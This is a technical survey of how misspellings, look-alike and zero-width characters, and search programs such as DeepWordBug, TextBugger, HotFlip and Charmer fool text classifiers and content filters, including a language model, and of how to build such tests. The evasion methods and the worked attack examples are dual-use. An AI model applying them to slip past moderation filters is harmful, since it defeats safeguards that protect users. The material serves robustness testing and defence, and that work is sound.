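How badly filters fail depends on how the writer chooses the changes. Pruthi and colleagues used a program to find the single most damaging character edit in each film review, which cut a BERT sentiment classifier's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%. Eger and Benz altered words at random. In their toxicity test, respelling words by sound lowered RoBERTa's score by at most about 10 percentage points, even at the 80% level. Inserting symbols into words lowered it by 30 points at that level and by much less at lower levels. The two experiments used different tasks and measures, so their results are not directly comparable, but the third premise looks strong for the search program and only moderately strong for someone who misspells words at random.

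Eger and Benz claim that character changes are more realistic on social media than paraphrases or synonyms. They argue that a user would have to know a model's training data or inner workings, or have unlimited access to its predictions, to find a synonym that fools it. Ordinary users have none of these, so they insert underscores, mistype words or spell them by sound.

The claim is convincing for the automated methods they have in mind, which search for a near-synonym that a model mishandles. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (*How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, 2023) give it some indirect support. They surveyed 378 people about such word-replacement attacks and concluded that the attacks are impractical wherever people check the text. They did not test misspellings.

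But people don't need a model's training data to replace a word. The TikTok creators who wrote "clock app" for "TikTok" knew nothing about the filter's internals and needed only an audience that would understand. Eger and Benz compare misspelling with algorithmic paraphrase, but not with the paraphrases any speaker can produce. The argument therefore needs a fourth premise, that people who meet a filter would rather respell a word than replace it. The evidence from TikTok, Roblox and Douyin gives no reason to assume that.

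The words Eger and Benz alter also don't fit their argument. They justify their catalogue with examples of spammers and people dodging censorship, but their program corrupts words at random, including harmless ones. An evader would alter "prize" and leave "your" alone. The kinds of alterations they use are plausible for an evader, but the random placement is more like a careless typist's mistakes.

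### The case against

Critics object that researchers invented most character-level attacks by studying models rather than people. *CRYPTEXT* (2023), which describes a database of altered spellings from social media, says the standard generators start from a model's known weaknesses rather than from observation, and concludes that they apply only to research on attacks.

Le and colleagues tested the objection with three such generators. TextBugger makes general edits such as swapping and replacing letters, VIPER adds accents, and DeepWordBug inserts homoglyphs (characters that look like others but have a different code). They used each one to generate every form it could of some offensive words, then looked for those forms in real comments. They did the same with ANTHRO, their own method, which collects altered spellings from real text.

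| Method | Forms of five words that at least 50 Reddit commenters had used | Forms of over 3,000 words found in 34 million news comments |
|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 126 of 244 (51.6%) | about 11,000 of 152,000 (7.1%) |
| VIPER | 1 of 31 (3.2%) | 25 of about 19,000 (0.13%) |
| DeepWordBug | 0 of 31 | 51 of about 19,000 (0.27%) |
| ANTHRO | 266 of 323 (82.4%) | about 16,000 of 29,000 (55.7%) |

The accent and homoglyph generators perform poorly, and hardly anybody types what they produce. TextBugger does better, at least for the five common words. ANTHRO's lead is less impressive than it looks, because Le and colleagues had collected its spellings partly from Reddit and other news comments. A spelling missing from the comments may also have been rare, or moderators may have deleted it.

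The mismatch can mislead a tester about which defence works. On toxic comments, VIPER changed RoBERTa's label every time, but stripping accents from the text first cut VIPER's success rate to 9%. The same step only cut ANTHRO's success rate from 84% to 77%. A tester who used VIPER alone would have concluded that stripping accents nearly solved the problem.

Real users also make few attempts to get past a classifier, and they copy spellings already in use. Many replace the word with something else entirely, which no limit on edit distance would cover.

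In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) accept much of this criticism and argue that security research should start from what real attackers want. They built a simple attack from rules of thumb collected from various sources. They report that it beat the more elaborate published methods overall and that a leading defence could not handle it. If so, a filter's owner can't take comfort in the fact that real users don't optimise their changes, because crude ones may be enough to get past the filter.

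### Two replies

Defenders of character-level tests can answer that repeated probing approximates a search. A Roblox player who changes a blocked word, watches for hash marks and changes it again repeats the same steps as a search program, but more slowly and with poorer feedback. Players and creators also copy each other, so a widely reused spelling can be seen as the result of a shared search. If 1,000 people each try five spellings and the successful ones spread, the community has made 5,000 queries, ten times as many as the search program above was allowed.

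The reply is persuasive about the number of attempts but not about which changes people try. A program that edits characters will never produce "clock app", however many queries it makes. People also favour spellings that sound right or make a joke, which may not be the ones that lower the classifier's score most.

Another reply is that a worst-case test limits what any user can find. Pruthi and colleagues' definition of robustness makes the reasoning exact. Let $C$ be the classifier, $s$ a text with correct label $y$, and $A(s)$ the set of all permitted alterations of $s$. Then

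$$R = \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\min_{s' \in A(s)} \mathbb{1}[C(s') = y]\Big]$$

The expression inside the brackets is 1 if the classifier labels every permitted version correctly, and 0 otherwise. $R$ is the average over all the texts. A real user who tries only some of the versions in $A(s)$ can succeed only on texts where some permitted version fools the classifier, so the classifier's accuracy against this user is at least $R$. Pruthi and colleagues call $R$ the worst case because a real adversary may manage only a few queries.

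The guarantee fails if the user steps outside $A(s)$, for example by typing "p.r.i.z.e" when the test allowed two edits. It also fails if the search was incomplete. Pruthi and colleagues try every permitted single edit, but for two edits they keep the most damaging first edit and search only for a second. They acknowledge that the resulting score is an upper bound on true robustness. If such a search fools a filter on 30 texts out of 100, the estimate is 70%, but the true $R$ might be 50%, and a lucky user could fool the filter on one of the 20 texts that the search missed.

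The dispute therefore depends on how much real evasion falls within the permitted set of changes. If most of it does, a character-level test is fair to a filter and somewhat severe. Otherwise, it measures resistance to typos and to a minority of evaders, and a high score is little evidence that the filter will catch the other evaders.

### How much of real evasion lies within one or two edits

There appears to be no published figure for the share of deliberately disguised words that lie within one or two edits of the original, or for the share that standard generators reproduce. Le and colleagues report the share of generated forms that people use, but a tester needs the share of people's forms that a generator produces. TextBugger's 126 matches would cover 63% of people's spellings if people used 200 forms of those five words, but only 12.6% if they used 1,000.

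The nearest available figures come from everyday writing. In *Lexical Normalisation of Short Text Messages*, Han and Baldwin (2011) studied non-standard words on Twitter, such as "shuld" and "b4". After they shortened any run of more than three identical letters to three, 40.4% of the words were within one edit of the standard form and 76.6% were within two. The share rose to 88.8% when they also counted words whose pronunciation differed from that of the standard form by at most one sound.

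These figures probably overstate the coverage of deliberate evasion. Han and Baldwin's tweets date from 2010, and most of the writers had no filter to avoid. Their definition also excluded any misspelling that is itself a dictionary word and any abbreviation that stands for several words, so it left out code words made of ordinary English, which are furthest from the original spelling.

ANTHRO's collection cannot supply the missing figure either. It gathers words that share a sound code with the target, but Le and colleagues' main experiments kept only those within one edit of it, so measuring edit distance on that set would only reflect the limit they chose. The mix of alterations in *NoisyHate* does not show how common each kind is, because Ye and colleagues deliberately favoured the rarer ones.

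Obtaining the figure would take an annotation project. The best source is a platform's own log, which can pair a blocked message with the user's next attempts. Kaushik and Hasan could record only what appeared on screen after masking, so they could not see the original words. A researcher without such logs could draw posts at random from a platform and pay people who know its slang to mark every disguised word and write down what it stands for. The researcher should not select posts by keyword or similar spelling, because either method would determine in advance which kinds of disguise could be found.

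The researcher would then compute the edit distance for each pair, once counting a swap as a single edit and once not, and put code words, emoji and split messages in a separate category. To measure a generator's coverage, they would run it on the intended words and count how many of the human spellings it produces exactly. They should count uses and distinct forms separately. If people write "pr1ze" 900 times and 100 other forms once each, a generator that makes only "pr1ze" covers 90% of the uses but about 1% of the forms.

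About 385 disguised words, drawn independently, would let researchers estimate a share near 50% to within five percentage points either way. Words from the same user or the same joke are not independent, so a real study would need more words, and researchers would have to repeat it as spellings change.

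## Making misspelled test text by rule or from real examples

A tester can alter text using fixed rules or collect spellings that people have really written. Rules can produce as much altered text as the tester wants, while real spellings take more work to collect and go out of date.

### Altering text by rule

A rule-based generator starts from a labeled message and makes four choices:

1. Which words may change. Most generators skip very short words, and some skip very common ones.
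2. Which of those words do change. The program picks at random for a careless typist. For an evader, it can find the words that matter most by deleting each word in turn and seeing how far a classifier's score moves.
3. How many words change.
4. What happens to each one.

For example, the program might turn "that was a lazy, careless answer" into "that was a lazy, careless anwser" to imitate a typing mistake, or into "that was a l@zy, car3less answer" to imitate deliberate evasion.

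Misspelled test text can contain fewer altered words than its stated rate implies. Eger and Benz alter each word with a probability equal to the target rate and stop once they have altered that share of the words. At a 20% rate, a ten-word comment can have at most two altered words but has about 1.5 on average, and roughly one such comment in nine is unchanged. Unchanged comments make a filter look better than it is, so it is safer to fix the number of altered words in advance, with a minimum of one.

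Some rules also have a rate for the letters inside each chosen word, and Eger and Benz set it equal to the word rate. The share of letters altered is therefore roughly the square of that rate. In a comment of ten five-letter words, a rule that replaces letters alters about two of the 50 letters at 20% and about 32 at 80%.

To imitate careless typing, a sensible error rate is the share of misspelled words in a few hundred of the service's own messages, with one error per misspelled word. An evader usually needs to change only one or two words per message, as long as they are the words that most affect the classifier's decision.

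### The Zéroe benchmark

Eger and Benz's benchmark, Zéroe, provides a convenient set of operations for altering text. They give nine in the abstract but list ten in the catalogue. They included full shuffle only for completeness, since they did not expect people to read it easily.

For each mode, the table gives an invented example and RoBERTa's area under the ROC curve (AUC) on comments altered that way. AUC is roughly the chance that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5, and RoBERTa scored 0.93 on the clean comments.

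| Mode | "my message" becomes | What it imitates | AUC at 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner shuffle | my masgese | letters typed out of order, exaggerated | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Full shuffle | ym gsemeas | nothing people do | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Intruders | my me:ssa:ge | symbols inserted to avoid a filter | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Disemvoweling | my mssg | text-message shorthand | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
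| Truncation | my messag | an unfinished word | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Segmentation | mymessage | a missed space bar | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Keyboard typo | my mrssage | a finger on the next key | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Natural typo | my mesage | errors that Wikipedia editors corrected | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Phonetic | my messidge | spelling by ear | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Visual | my mëssāge | look-alike letters | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.48 |

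RoBERTa's performance fell only slightly on the kinds of errors people make by accident. Eger and Benz suggest this is because the toxic comments it was trained on already contained missing spaces and typos. Look-alike letters were the only change that lowered its score by more than three points at the 20% rate, and at the 80% rate they reduced it to the level of guessing.

The table is a poor guide to which mode is most dangerous, though, because the modes alter different amounts of text. Truncation removes one letter per chosen word at every rate, while the intruder and visual modes alter more letters in each word as the rate rises. Eger and Benz found that the damage grew roughly in line with the total number of edits. A tester comparing modes should give each the same number of edits per message.

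The phonetic result probably overstates how well RoBERTa handles words respelled by sound. One neural network turns a word into its sounds, a second turns the sounds back into letters, and the program keeps the new spelling only if it still sounds similar. Few words changed, because many respellings were identical to the original word and the program rejected others. The score of 0.91 is therefore weak evidence of how RoBERTa would handle a spelling such as "awetistic".

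Symbols and look-alike letters also cause the tokenizer to split words into many more tokens. Eger and Benz think some comments may have exceeded RoBERTa's length limit, in which case the model would not have processed the end. A tester should count the tokens before and after changing the text, to tell errors caused by truncation from errors caused by the altered characters.

AUC can also stay the same when misspellings make a working filter less effective. If the same misspellings lowered every comment's score by 0.2, the ranking and the AUC would not change, but a site with a fixed threshold would miss many more toxic comments.

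### Look-alike and invisible characters

Homoglyphs are characters that look alike, and they can come from different alphabets. The Cyrillic letter er looks like a Latin "p", but Unicode, the standard that numbers the world's characters, numbers it U+0440 instead of U+0070. If a spammer types "prize" with the Cyrillic letter, readers see the usual word, but it doesn't match "prize" in a list of banned words.

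Text can also be altered with invisible characters, such as the zero-width space (Unicode 200B). "Prize" with one in the middle looks normal but has six characters, and a tokeniser may split it in two. Both tricks take a single edit, but a test that uses only the 26 English letters can't produce them.

People don't make these changes by accident, and Le and colleagues' counts of real comments suggest that few type them on purpose. They belong to the writer who uses software, such as a spammer. A test for that writer should include:

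- Greek and Cyrillic letters that resemble Latin ones
- accented letters, and the full-width letters that East Asian keyboards produce
- zero-width characters inside the words most likely to trigger the filter
- characters that control text direction, which can make the stored order of letters differ from the order on the screen

The test text also needs harmless messages that contain the characters used for obfuscation. Many emoji, including most family pictures, are several emoji joined with a zero-width character. Persian writers use a different zero-width character inside ordinary words, and Russian text contains many letters that look Latin. A filter that treats every such character as a disguise will flag all of these messages.

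Results depend heavily on how the text is processed before the model reads it. Le and colleagues found that VIPER's accents fooled RoBERTa every time but changed BERT's label on only 8% of toxic comments, because the version of BERT they used strips accents automatically. DeepWordBug's homoglyphs changed 56% of BERT's labels, but only 4% after a conversion table had turned accented and look-alike letters back into plain ones. The tester should therefore send altered text through the whole system and not straight to the model. It also helps to check whether a spreadsheet or web form has silently removed the altered characters.

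Researchers now test detectors of machine-written text with the same changes. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *WAVEDETECT*, used RAID, a benchmark with 11 kinds of attack, including homoglyphs, zero-width characters and paraphrase. Their detector scored an AUC of 0.98 on RAID when trained with altered examples and a wider range of generated text, and 0.84 when trained without either.

### Collecting the spellings people use

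Le and colleagues took the real spellings in ANTHRO from 18.3 million texts in nine collections, including Wikipedia and Reddit comments, tweets, news comments and search queries. They chose sources likely to contain abuse because disguised words are common there.

The next step groups words that sound alike. Soundex, an old system for indexing surnames, keeps a word's first letter, drops the vowels and turns the other consonants into digits, so "Smith" and "Smyth" both become S530. Le and colleagues' modified version treats look-alikes such as "0" and "o" as the same letter, and it can keep the first two characters instead of one, which separates more words that only sound similar. In this version, "dirty" and "dirrrty" both become DI630.

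To find variants of a word, the program looks up all spellings with the same code and keeps those within a chosen edit distance. "Dirrrty" is two edits from "dirty", so the limit must be at least two to find it. The full collection holds more than 600,000 spellings and distinguishes capital from lowercase letters, because people use capitals to add meaning, as in "democRATs".

A tester can draw from this collection at random or let a program choose. Le and colleagues used a program that ranked the words in a message by their effect on the classifier, then replaced them one at a time with the variant that lowered the score most, until the label changed. They compared it with TextBugger, which searches in a similar way but generates its misspellings by rule. They tested both on three random samples of 200 messages from each of three datasets (toxic comments, hate speech and cyberbullying).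 The table shows attack success rates averaged over the three datasets, before and after an automatic clean-up that removed accents and look-alikes and corrected spelling.

| Source of spellings | BERT, no clean-up | BERT, cleaned | RoBERTa, no clean-up | RoBERTa, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 83% | 69% | 79% | 64% |
| ANTHRO | 75% | 63% | 85% | 84% |
| Both together | 89% | 83% | 92% | 91% |

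The 83% and 91% in the bottom row, which Le and colleagues highlight in their abstract, are for the combined method. ANTHRO alone did worse than TextBugger against BERT but better against RoBERTa. This is partly because ANTHRO changes capitals, which TextBugger never does, and RoBERTa distinguishes capitals while this version of BERT ignores them. The clean-up hardly affected ANTHRO's success against RoBERTa, which makes sense if spelling correctors learn from the kind of errors that rules produce.

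The combination did best in every case, but it had more candidates to choose from, and trying each one uses a query. Its lead might be smaller with a limit of 50 queries per message.

Le and colleagues then asked people to compare the two methods on toxic comments where both had fooled BERT. Each judge saw the original comment and the two altered versions. Some judges chose the version that better kept the meaning, and others chose the one more likely to have been written by a person. A score of 0.5 means no preference.

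| Judges | ANTHRO keeps the meaning better | ANTHRO looks more human |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Professional annotators | 0.75 | 0.70 |

The second column is Le and colleagues' measure of stealth. They describe these results as improvements of over 50% and 40%, but those figures are relative to the 0.5 expected from a coin toss, so a 40% improvement means that judges preferred ANTHRO about 70% of the time. Each test used only about 50 observations, though all four differences were statistically significant. The combined method had a smaller advantage in preserving meaning (0.64 and 0.68) and about the same advantage in looking human.

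The judges' reasons are useful for writing misspelling rules. The judges found "faiilure" more believable than "faioure", and preferred "gaarbage" to "garage", which is a different word. Doubling a letter keeps the sound of a word, while hitting a random key usually changes it. Some judges relied on whether they had seen a spelling on Reddit or YouTube.

ANTHRO's sound codes work only for English. Two of its nine collections are private, and Le and colleagues decided not to publish the full list of spellings because it could help people evade filters. An outside tester must therefore ask for access or collect a new list. Some of the "variants" are actually different words. Ye and colleagues point out that ANTHRO treats "maim" and "mam" as sounding alike, so it can offer one as a spelling of the other.

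### NoisyHate

Ye and colleagues dealt with that last problem by having people check every sentence. They began with comments from Civil Comments, a collection of about two million news-site comments with toxicity ratings, and removed those with emoji, symbols or non-standard words. They trained BERT on the collection, then deleted each word of a comment in turn to find the one that most affected BERT's score. They replaced only that word with a spelling from ANTHRO, reasoning that one bad respelling could make workers reject the whole sentence. This gave 2,120 sentences, and 1,339 remained after crowd workers reviewed them.

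The spellings fall into five types: repeated letters, missing letters, symbols or digits, changed capitals, and capitals that spell a second word ("repubLIEcans"), which a program making random changes would almost never produce. Workers preferred this last type and kept 88.8% of the sentences that used it.

With a threshold of 0.5, a RoBERTa model trained to detect offensive tweets caught 91.5% of the clean comments. It caught at most 55.7% of the altered versions, which had one misspelled word each, a drop of at least 35 percentage points. Perspective did best on the altered versions, catching 67.2%. Every comment in NoisyHate is toxic, so the dataset cannot be used to measure false positives.

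Ye and colleagues also measured how often four spelling correctors restored the original word:

| Corrector | Repeated letters | Missing letters | Symbols | Changed capitals | All types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google search suggestions | 70% | 75% | 32% | 93% | 76% |
| pyspellchecker | 54% | 48% | 81% | 95% | 73% |
| Bing Spell Check | 41% | 53% | 43% | 94% | 63% |
| NeuSpell | 29% | 55% | 45% | 87% | 58% |

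The last column overstates the correctors' accuracy because Ye and colleagues converted every answer to lower case before comparing it with the original. A corrector that left "sTuPId" alone would count as correct. The first three columns are more informative, and no corrector does well on all of them. Pyspellchecker, a simple program that looks for common words within a small edit distance, beat the neural corrector NeuSpell overall. Ye and colleagues think this is because it always guesses, while the others leave a word alone when their confidence is low. Guessing helps here because every sentence contains a disguised word, but on ordinary messages it would also wrongly change names and slang.

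### Rules for other writing systems

English rules assume an alphabet of separate letters and a keyboard that types them directly. Many languages break one of these assumptions.

In Arabic, several letters share a shape and differ only in their dots. Alshemali and Kalita, in *Character-level Adversarial Examples in Arabic*, used studies of learners' spelling mistakes to sort easily confused letters into 13 groups. The largest contains the letters for b, t, th, n and y. Their program found the most influential word in a text, tried every swap within these groups, and kept the most damaging one. One wrong letter cut a BERT news classifier's accuracy from 90% to 67.5%. On book reviews, changing one word cut an older neural network's accuracy from 80% to 54.5%, and changing five cut it to 48.4%.

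The rule imitates learners' errors, but learners don't pick the most damaging letter, so these figures represent attacks by a search program better than careless typing. Alshemali and Kalita also discarded any swap that produced a real Arabic word. This helps when the altered text has to keep its meaning, but learners also write real words by mistake, and a test for false positives should include them. Alshemali and Kalita did not test whether people could read the altered texts. Some of Zéroe's modes make little sense in Arabic. Disemvoweling, for example, has much less to remove because everyday Arabic already leaves out most short vowels.

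Japanese writers usually type a word's sound in Latin letters, and software called an input method editor (IME) converts it into Japanese characters. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (Mibayashi and Ohshima, 2026) bases its error rules on this process. Typing "sanka" gives 参加, "participation", but swapping the last two letters to type "sanak" gives the meaningless 三亜k. That single slip makes three edits to a two-character word, so an edit limit borrowed from English would exclude an ordinary typing error. The writer can also type "sanka" correctly but pick 酸化, "oxidation", which sounds the same.

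Their program generates such errors by converting the Japanese text to Latin letters, altering a keystroke, and converting it back. They altered 10% of the eligible characters or words in 384 multiple-choice questions and gave the questions to 11 language models.

| Error | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60.9% |
| Two keys swapped | 56.2% |
| One wrong key | 54.2% |
| Wrong word with the same sound | 60.5% |
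| English word typed in Japanese mode | 60.9% |
| Full-width letters and digits | 61.0% |

Sound-alike words may still cause classifier errors. These were exam-style questions, in which the rest of the sentence and the answer choices often make the meaning clear, while the meaning of a short abusive message may depend on one word. The last two rules also alter only Latin letters and digits, so they leave a question written entirely in Japanese characters unchanged. The largest model had about 20 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

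Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025) explain in *destroR* that attacks designed for English depend on synonym dictionaries, paraphrase collections and programs that measure whether two sentences mean the same thing, most of which are scarce for Bangla. Writers also mix Bangla with English and often spell Bangla in Latin letters. Ahmed and colleagues tested paraphrases, translation into English and back, and word replacement, but gave no rules for making misspellings.

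A tester would have to write rules that suit the Bangla script. Most Bangla vowels within a word are signs attached to a consonant, and Unicode stores each sign as a separate character. An English rule that swaps two neighbouring characters can therefore separate a sign from its consonant and produce an error that no Bangla typist would make. The rule should move or replace the consonant and its sign together. A second set of rules should cover the different ways people spell the same Bangla word in Latin letters.

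## Searching for the misspelling that does most damage

Altering words at random measures how well a classifier handles a typical misspelling, but someone trying to get past a filter needs only one spelling that works. Suppose a word has 231 one-edit forms and 12 of them get a message through. A single random edit succeeds about 5% of the time, so a test with one random edit per message would make the filter look 95% reliable, even though a program that tried all 231 forms would always get the message through.

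Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, compared misspelling random words with misspelling the words that most influence a classifier. Their program, DeepWordBug, changes single characters in up to 30 words of a text. They tested it on eight datasets of news, reviews, spam and other texts. One target was an LSTM, a neural network that reads a text in order, here one whole word at a time. On average, the network lost 7% of its original accuracy when the program altered random words and 68% when it altered the most influential ones. On news stories, accuracy fell from 90.5% to 89.3% with random words and to 21.3% with chosen ones.

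Thirty edits is a lot for those news stories, which average about 41 words, and people might struggle to read the result. The spam emails average 190 words, so 30 edits change only 16% of the words. On the emails, random edits cut the network's accuracy from 96.4% to 67.8%, and chosen edits cut it to 25.8%.

### Counting the possible edits

For a word of $n$ letters and an alphabet of $k$ letters, the single edits are:

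- $n$ deletions
- $n-1$ swaps of neighbouring letters
- $n(k-1)$ substitutions
- $(n+1)k$ insertions, since a new letter can go before, between or after the existing ones

With a 26-letter alphabet, a four-letter word allows 4 deletions, 3 swaps of adjacent letters, 100 substitutions and 130 insertions, or 237 operations in total. For "dull", these give only 231 distinct altered forms, because deleting either "l" gives "dul", swapping the two "l"s changes nothing, and inserting a letter just before an identical one gives the same string as inserting it just after.

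In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) count the possible edits to a whole text. They place an empty slot between adjacent characters and at both ends, so a text of $L$ characters has $2L+1$ positions. Filling an empty slot is an insertion, and emptying a filled one is a deletion. Each position can hold any of the $k$ characters or nothing, so there are at most $(k+1)(2L+1)$ versions within one edit. For their longest news story, which has 844 characters, an alphabet of 26 letters gives an upper bound of about 45,600 versions for one edit and 2.1 billion for two.

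*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* frames the worst case in terms of a margin, the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. In this 2025 paper, a classifier is safe on a text $S$ with correct label $y$ if

$$f(S')_y - \max_{\hat{y} \neq y} f(S')_{\hat{y}} > 0 \quad \text{for every } S' \text{ with } d_{\text{Lev}}(S,S') \le r$$

where $f$ gives the scores, $S'$ is an altered version and $r$ is the number of edits allowed. A search program looks for an $S'$ that makes the margin negative.

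### Ranking the words first

DeepWordBug and TextBugger both shorten the search. They rank the words by how far the classifier's score falls without each one, then edit only the highest-ranked words.

In an example with invented scores, a classifier gives the review "a dull film with a weak plot" a score of 0.90 for "negative" and labels any review that scores above 0.5 as negative.

| Word removed | Score without it | Fall |
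|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| weak | 0.71 | 0.19 |
| plot | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| film | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| a, with, a (one at a time) | 0.90 | 0.00 |

The program first tries three edits to "dull": "dul" scores 0.70, "du ll" 0.66 and "du1l" 0.58. It keeps "du1l", but the review is still labeled negative, so the program moves on to "weak". With "du1l" in place, "wek" scores 0.49, "we ak" 0.45 and "we@k" 0.36. The final text is "a du1l film with a we@k plot", which the classifier labels positive.

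This search took 14 queries: one for the original, seven for the ranking and six for the edits. The review has five four-letter words, and there are about 562,000 ways to pick two of them and make one edit in each.

To rank words, DeepWordBug usually replaces each one with the unknown-word token instead of deleting it. Gao and colleagues also tried scoring only the text up to each word, with and without that word, and doing the same with the text from each word to the end. After ranking, DeepWordBug makes one random edit in each top word, without comparing alternatives, until it reaches its edit limit. That is enough against a model with a fixed word list, because nearly every misspelling becomes the same unknown-word token. In their tests, the kind of edit made little difference, except that swaps did worse because each one counts as two edits. Enlarging the model's dictionary from 5,000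 to 20,000 words also made little difference.

TextBugger, from Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TextBugger*, was designed with longer texts in mind. It scores each sentence separately, drops those whose own label differs from the label of the whole text, and starts with the most influential sentence. For each important word it tries five changes:

- a space inside a short word
- a deleted inner letter
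- two swapped inner letters
- a look-alike character or a neighbouring key
- a different word with a similar meaning

The attack keeps whichever change lowers the score most. It stops when the label changes, or fails if a similarity measure shows that the text has become too different from the original. The last of the five changes is not a misspelling, so a tester measuring resistance to misspellings should switch it off.

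TextBugger changed the label of every film review Li and colleagues tested on Amazon's and Microsoft's sentiment services. Human readers still recognised 94.9% of its altered texts correctly.

Ranking words by how far the score falls when each is removed has three weaknesses. It needs a score, because a filter that returns only "blocked" will usually return "blocked" whichever single word is missing. It also takes at least one query per word, so a user with five attempts could not rank the seven words of the review. And it can overlook words that have the same effect as each other. If either "dull" or "weak" were enough to keep the score at 0.90, removing only one of them would not lower it, and both would end up at the bottom of the list.

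### HotFlip: estimating every substitution at once

A tester who has the model's parameters can avoid most of these queries. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) does this with the gradient, which measures how quickly the model's error changes as each part of its input changes.

Their target model reads characters, and each character reaches it as a one-hot vector. This is a list with one entry for every character in the alphabet, in which the entry for the actual character is 1 and all the others are 0. Changing "u" to "a" lowers the "u" entry from 1 to 0 and raises the "a" entry from 0 to 1. Let $J$ be the loss, a number that grows as the model becomes more wrong, and let $x_{ij}^{(a)}$ be the entry for character $a$ at the $j$th letter of the $i$th word. The estimated gain from changing $a$ to $b$ is

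$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{ij}^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{ij}^{(a)}}$$

For example, suppose that at the second letter of "dull" the derivative is 0.2 for "u", 0.5 for "i" and 0.9 for "a" (again invented). The estimated gain is 0.3 for "dill" and 0.7 for "dall", so the program chooses "dall". One forward and one backward pass through the model give the derivatives for every character at every position, so the program can compare all the substitutions without testing each one.

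The gradient-based estimate can be wrong because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change, and replacing a letter is a large one. The loss may rise steeply at first and then level off, which makes the estimate too high. Edits also affect one another. Once "dull" has become "dall", the best change to "weak" may be different, so HotFlip recalculates the gradient after each edit. It uses beam search, keeping the ten most promising partly altered texts at each step.

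The effects of insertions and deletions are harder to estimate because they shift all the later letters of the word. HotFlip treats an insertion as a chain of substitutions, and each extra substitution adds its own error. It adds up the estimates and scales the sum down to make it comparable with a single substitution.

The character formula does not work on models that read word pieces, because changing a letter can make the tokeniser produce entirely different pieces, and gradients cannot be computed through that step.

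Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on AG's News, a standard collection of news stories sorted into four topics. Their classifier built its representation of each word from the characters in it. HotFlip could alter up to 10% of a story's characters, and it succeeded on about 98% of stories. To push the classifier to a wrong label with a confidence of at least 0.5, it altered an average of 4.18% of the characters, or about eight in a 200-character story. In one story, changing "mood" to "mooP" moved the label from world news to science and technology. People given 600 stories, half of them altered, labeled the altered stories almost as accurately as the clean ones (a median of 85.7%, against 87.5%).

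Gao and colleagues compared their ranking with one based on gradients, which did much worse against the word-reading LSTM, lowering accuracy by an average of 16%. This is weak evidence against HotFlip, because the gradient ranking used the size of the gradient only to choose which words to alter, while HotFlip also uses the gradient to choose the replacement character. Against a network that read characters, the gradient ranking did better on spam, cutting accuracy to 69.0%, compared with 75.4% for DeepWordBug's best ranking.

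### Charmer

Charmer, the program that Abad Rocamora and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs only the model's scores but searches much more thoroughly than DeepWordBug. It can change any position in the text, including spaces and the first and last letters of words. For each edit it goes through these steps:

1. It puts a space in each of the $2L+1$ positions in turn, or deletes the character if it is already a space, and records how much the margin shrinks.
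2. It keeps the 20 positions with the largest effect.
3. At each of these it tries every character in the alphabet, and also tries leaving the position empty.
4. It keeps the single most damaging version and stops if the label has changed. Otherwise it starts again from step 1 with the altered text.

The program repeats step 1 after every edit because each edit can make another position more important. It makes at most 10 edits per text, or 20 for the longer news stories. Keeping more than 20 positions slowed the program down and raised its success rate only slightly.

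This thorough search takes many queries. The 28-character review has 57 positions, and with 26 letters and the space there are 28 options at each of the 20 chosen positions. One edit therefore takes 57 + 560 = 617 queries, more than the 500 that the example threat model allowed for a whole message. A faster version, Charmer-Fast, keeps only one position and takes 85 queries.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran Charmer and the older programs on the same texts. Each cell below gives the attack success rate, then the average number of edits. The film reviews are single sentences from SST-2, a standard sentiment dataset, and the news stories are from AG's News.

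| Program | Film reviews, BERT | News stories, BERT | Film reviews, Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 81.4%, 3.7 edits | 60.5%, 11.8 edits | 50.8%, 5.2 edits |
| TextBugger | 68.5%, 6.0 edits | 50.9%, 19.8 edits | 41.9%, 9.0 edits |
| Charmer-Fast | 100%, 1.7 edits | 95.9%, 4.9 edits | 95.5%, 2.6 edits |
| Charmer | 100%, 1.5 edits | 98.5%, 3.7 edits | not run |

The Charmer paper includes tests on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2-Chat, a chatbot model from Meta. The model was given instructions to classify each text, and the probabilities of its possible answers were used as scores. These tests used only Charmer-Fast because querying a model of that size takes a lot of computation. The paper reports that Charmer succeeds more than 95% of the time in every test, but the attack's success rate against Llama 2-Chat was 93.5% on one dataset of question-and-sentence pairs.

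These results challenge the belief that character-level attacks are easy to stop. That belief rests on defences that recognise misspelled words before classification, such as the spelling corrector of Pruthi and colleagues. Abad Rocamora and colleagues object that researchers tested these defences only against attackers who obeyed strict rules. As in Pruthi and colleagues' test, attackers had to leave first letters, last letters and short words alone. They also could not edit the same word twice or use any characters except lower-case English letters.

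One of the two defences gives similar spellings the same code. Charmer beat it on only 0.96% of film reviews under all five rules, but on 98.09% when only the lower-case rule was dropped. With no rules, Charmer beat both defences every time.

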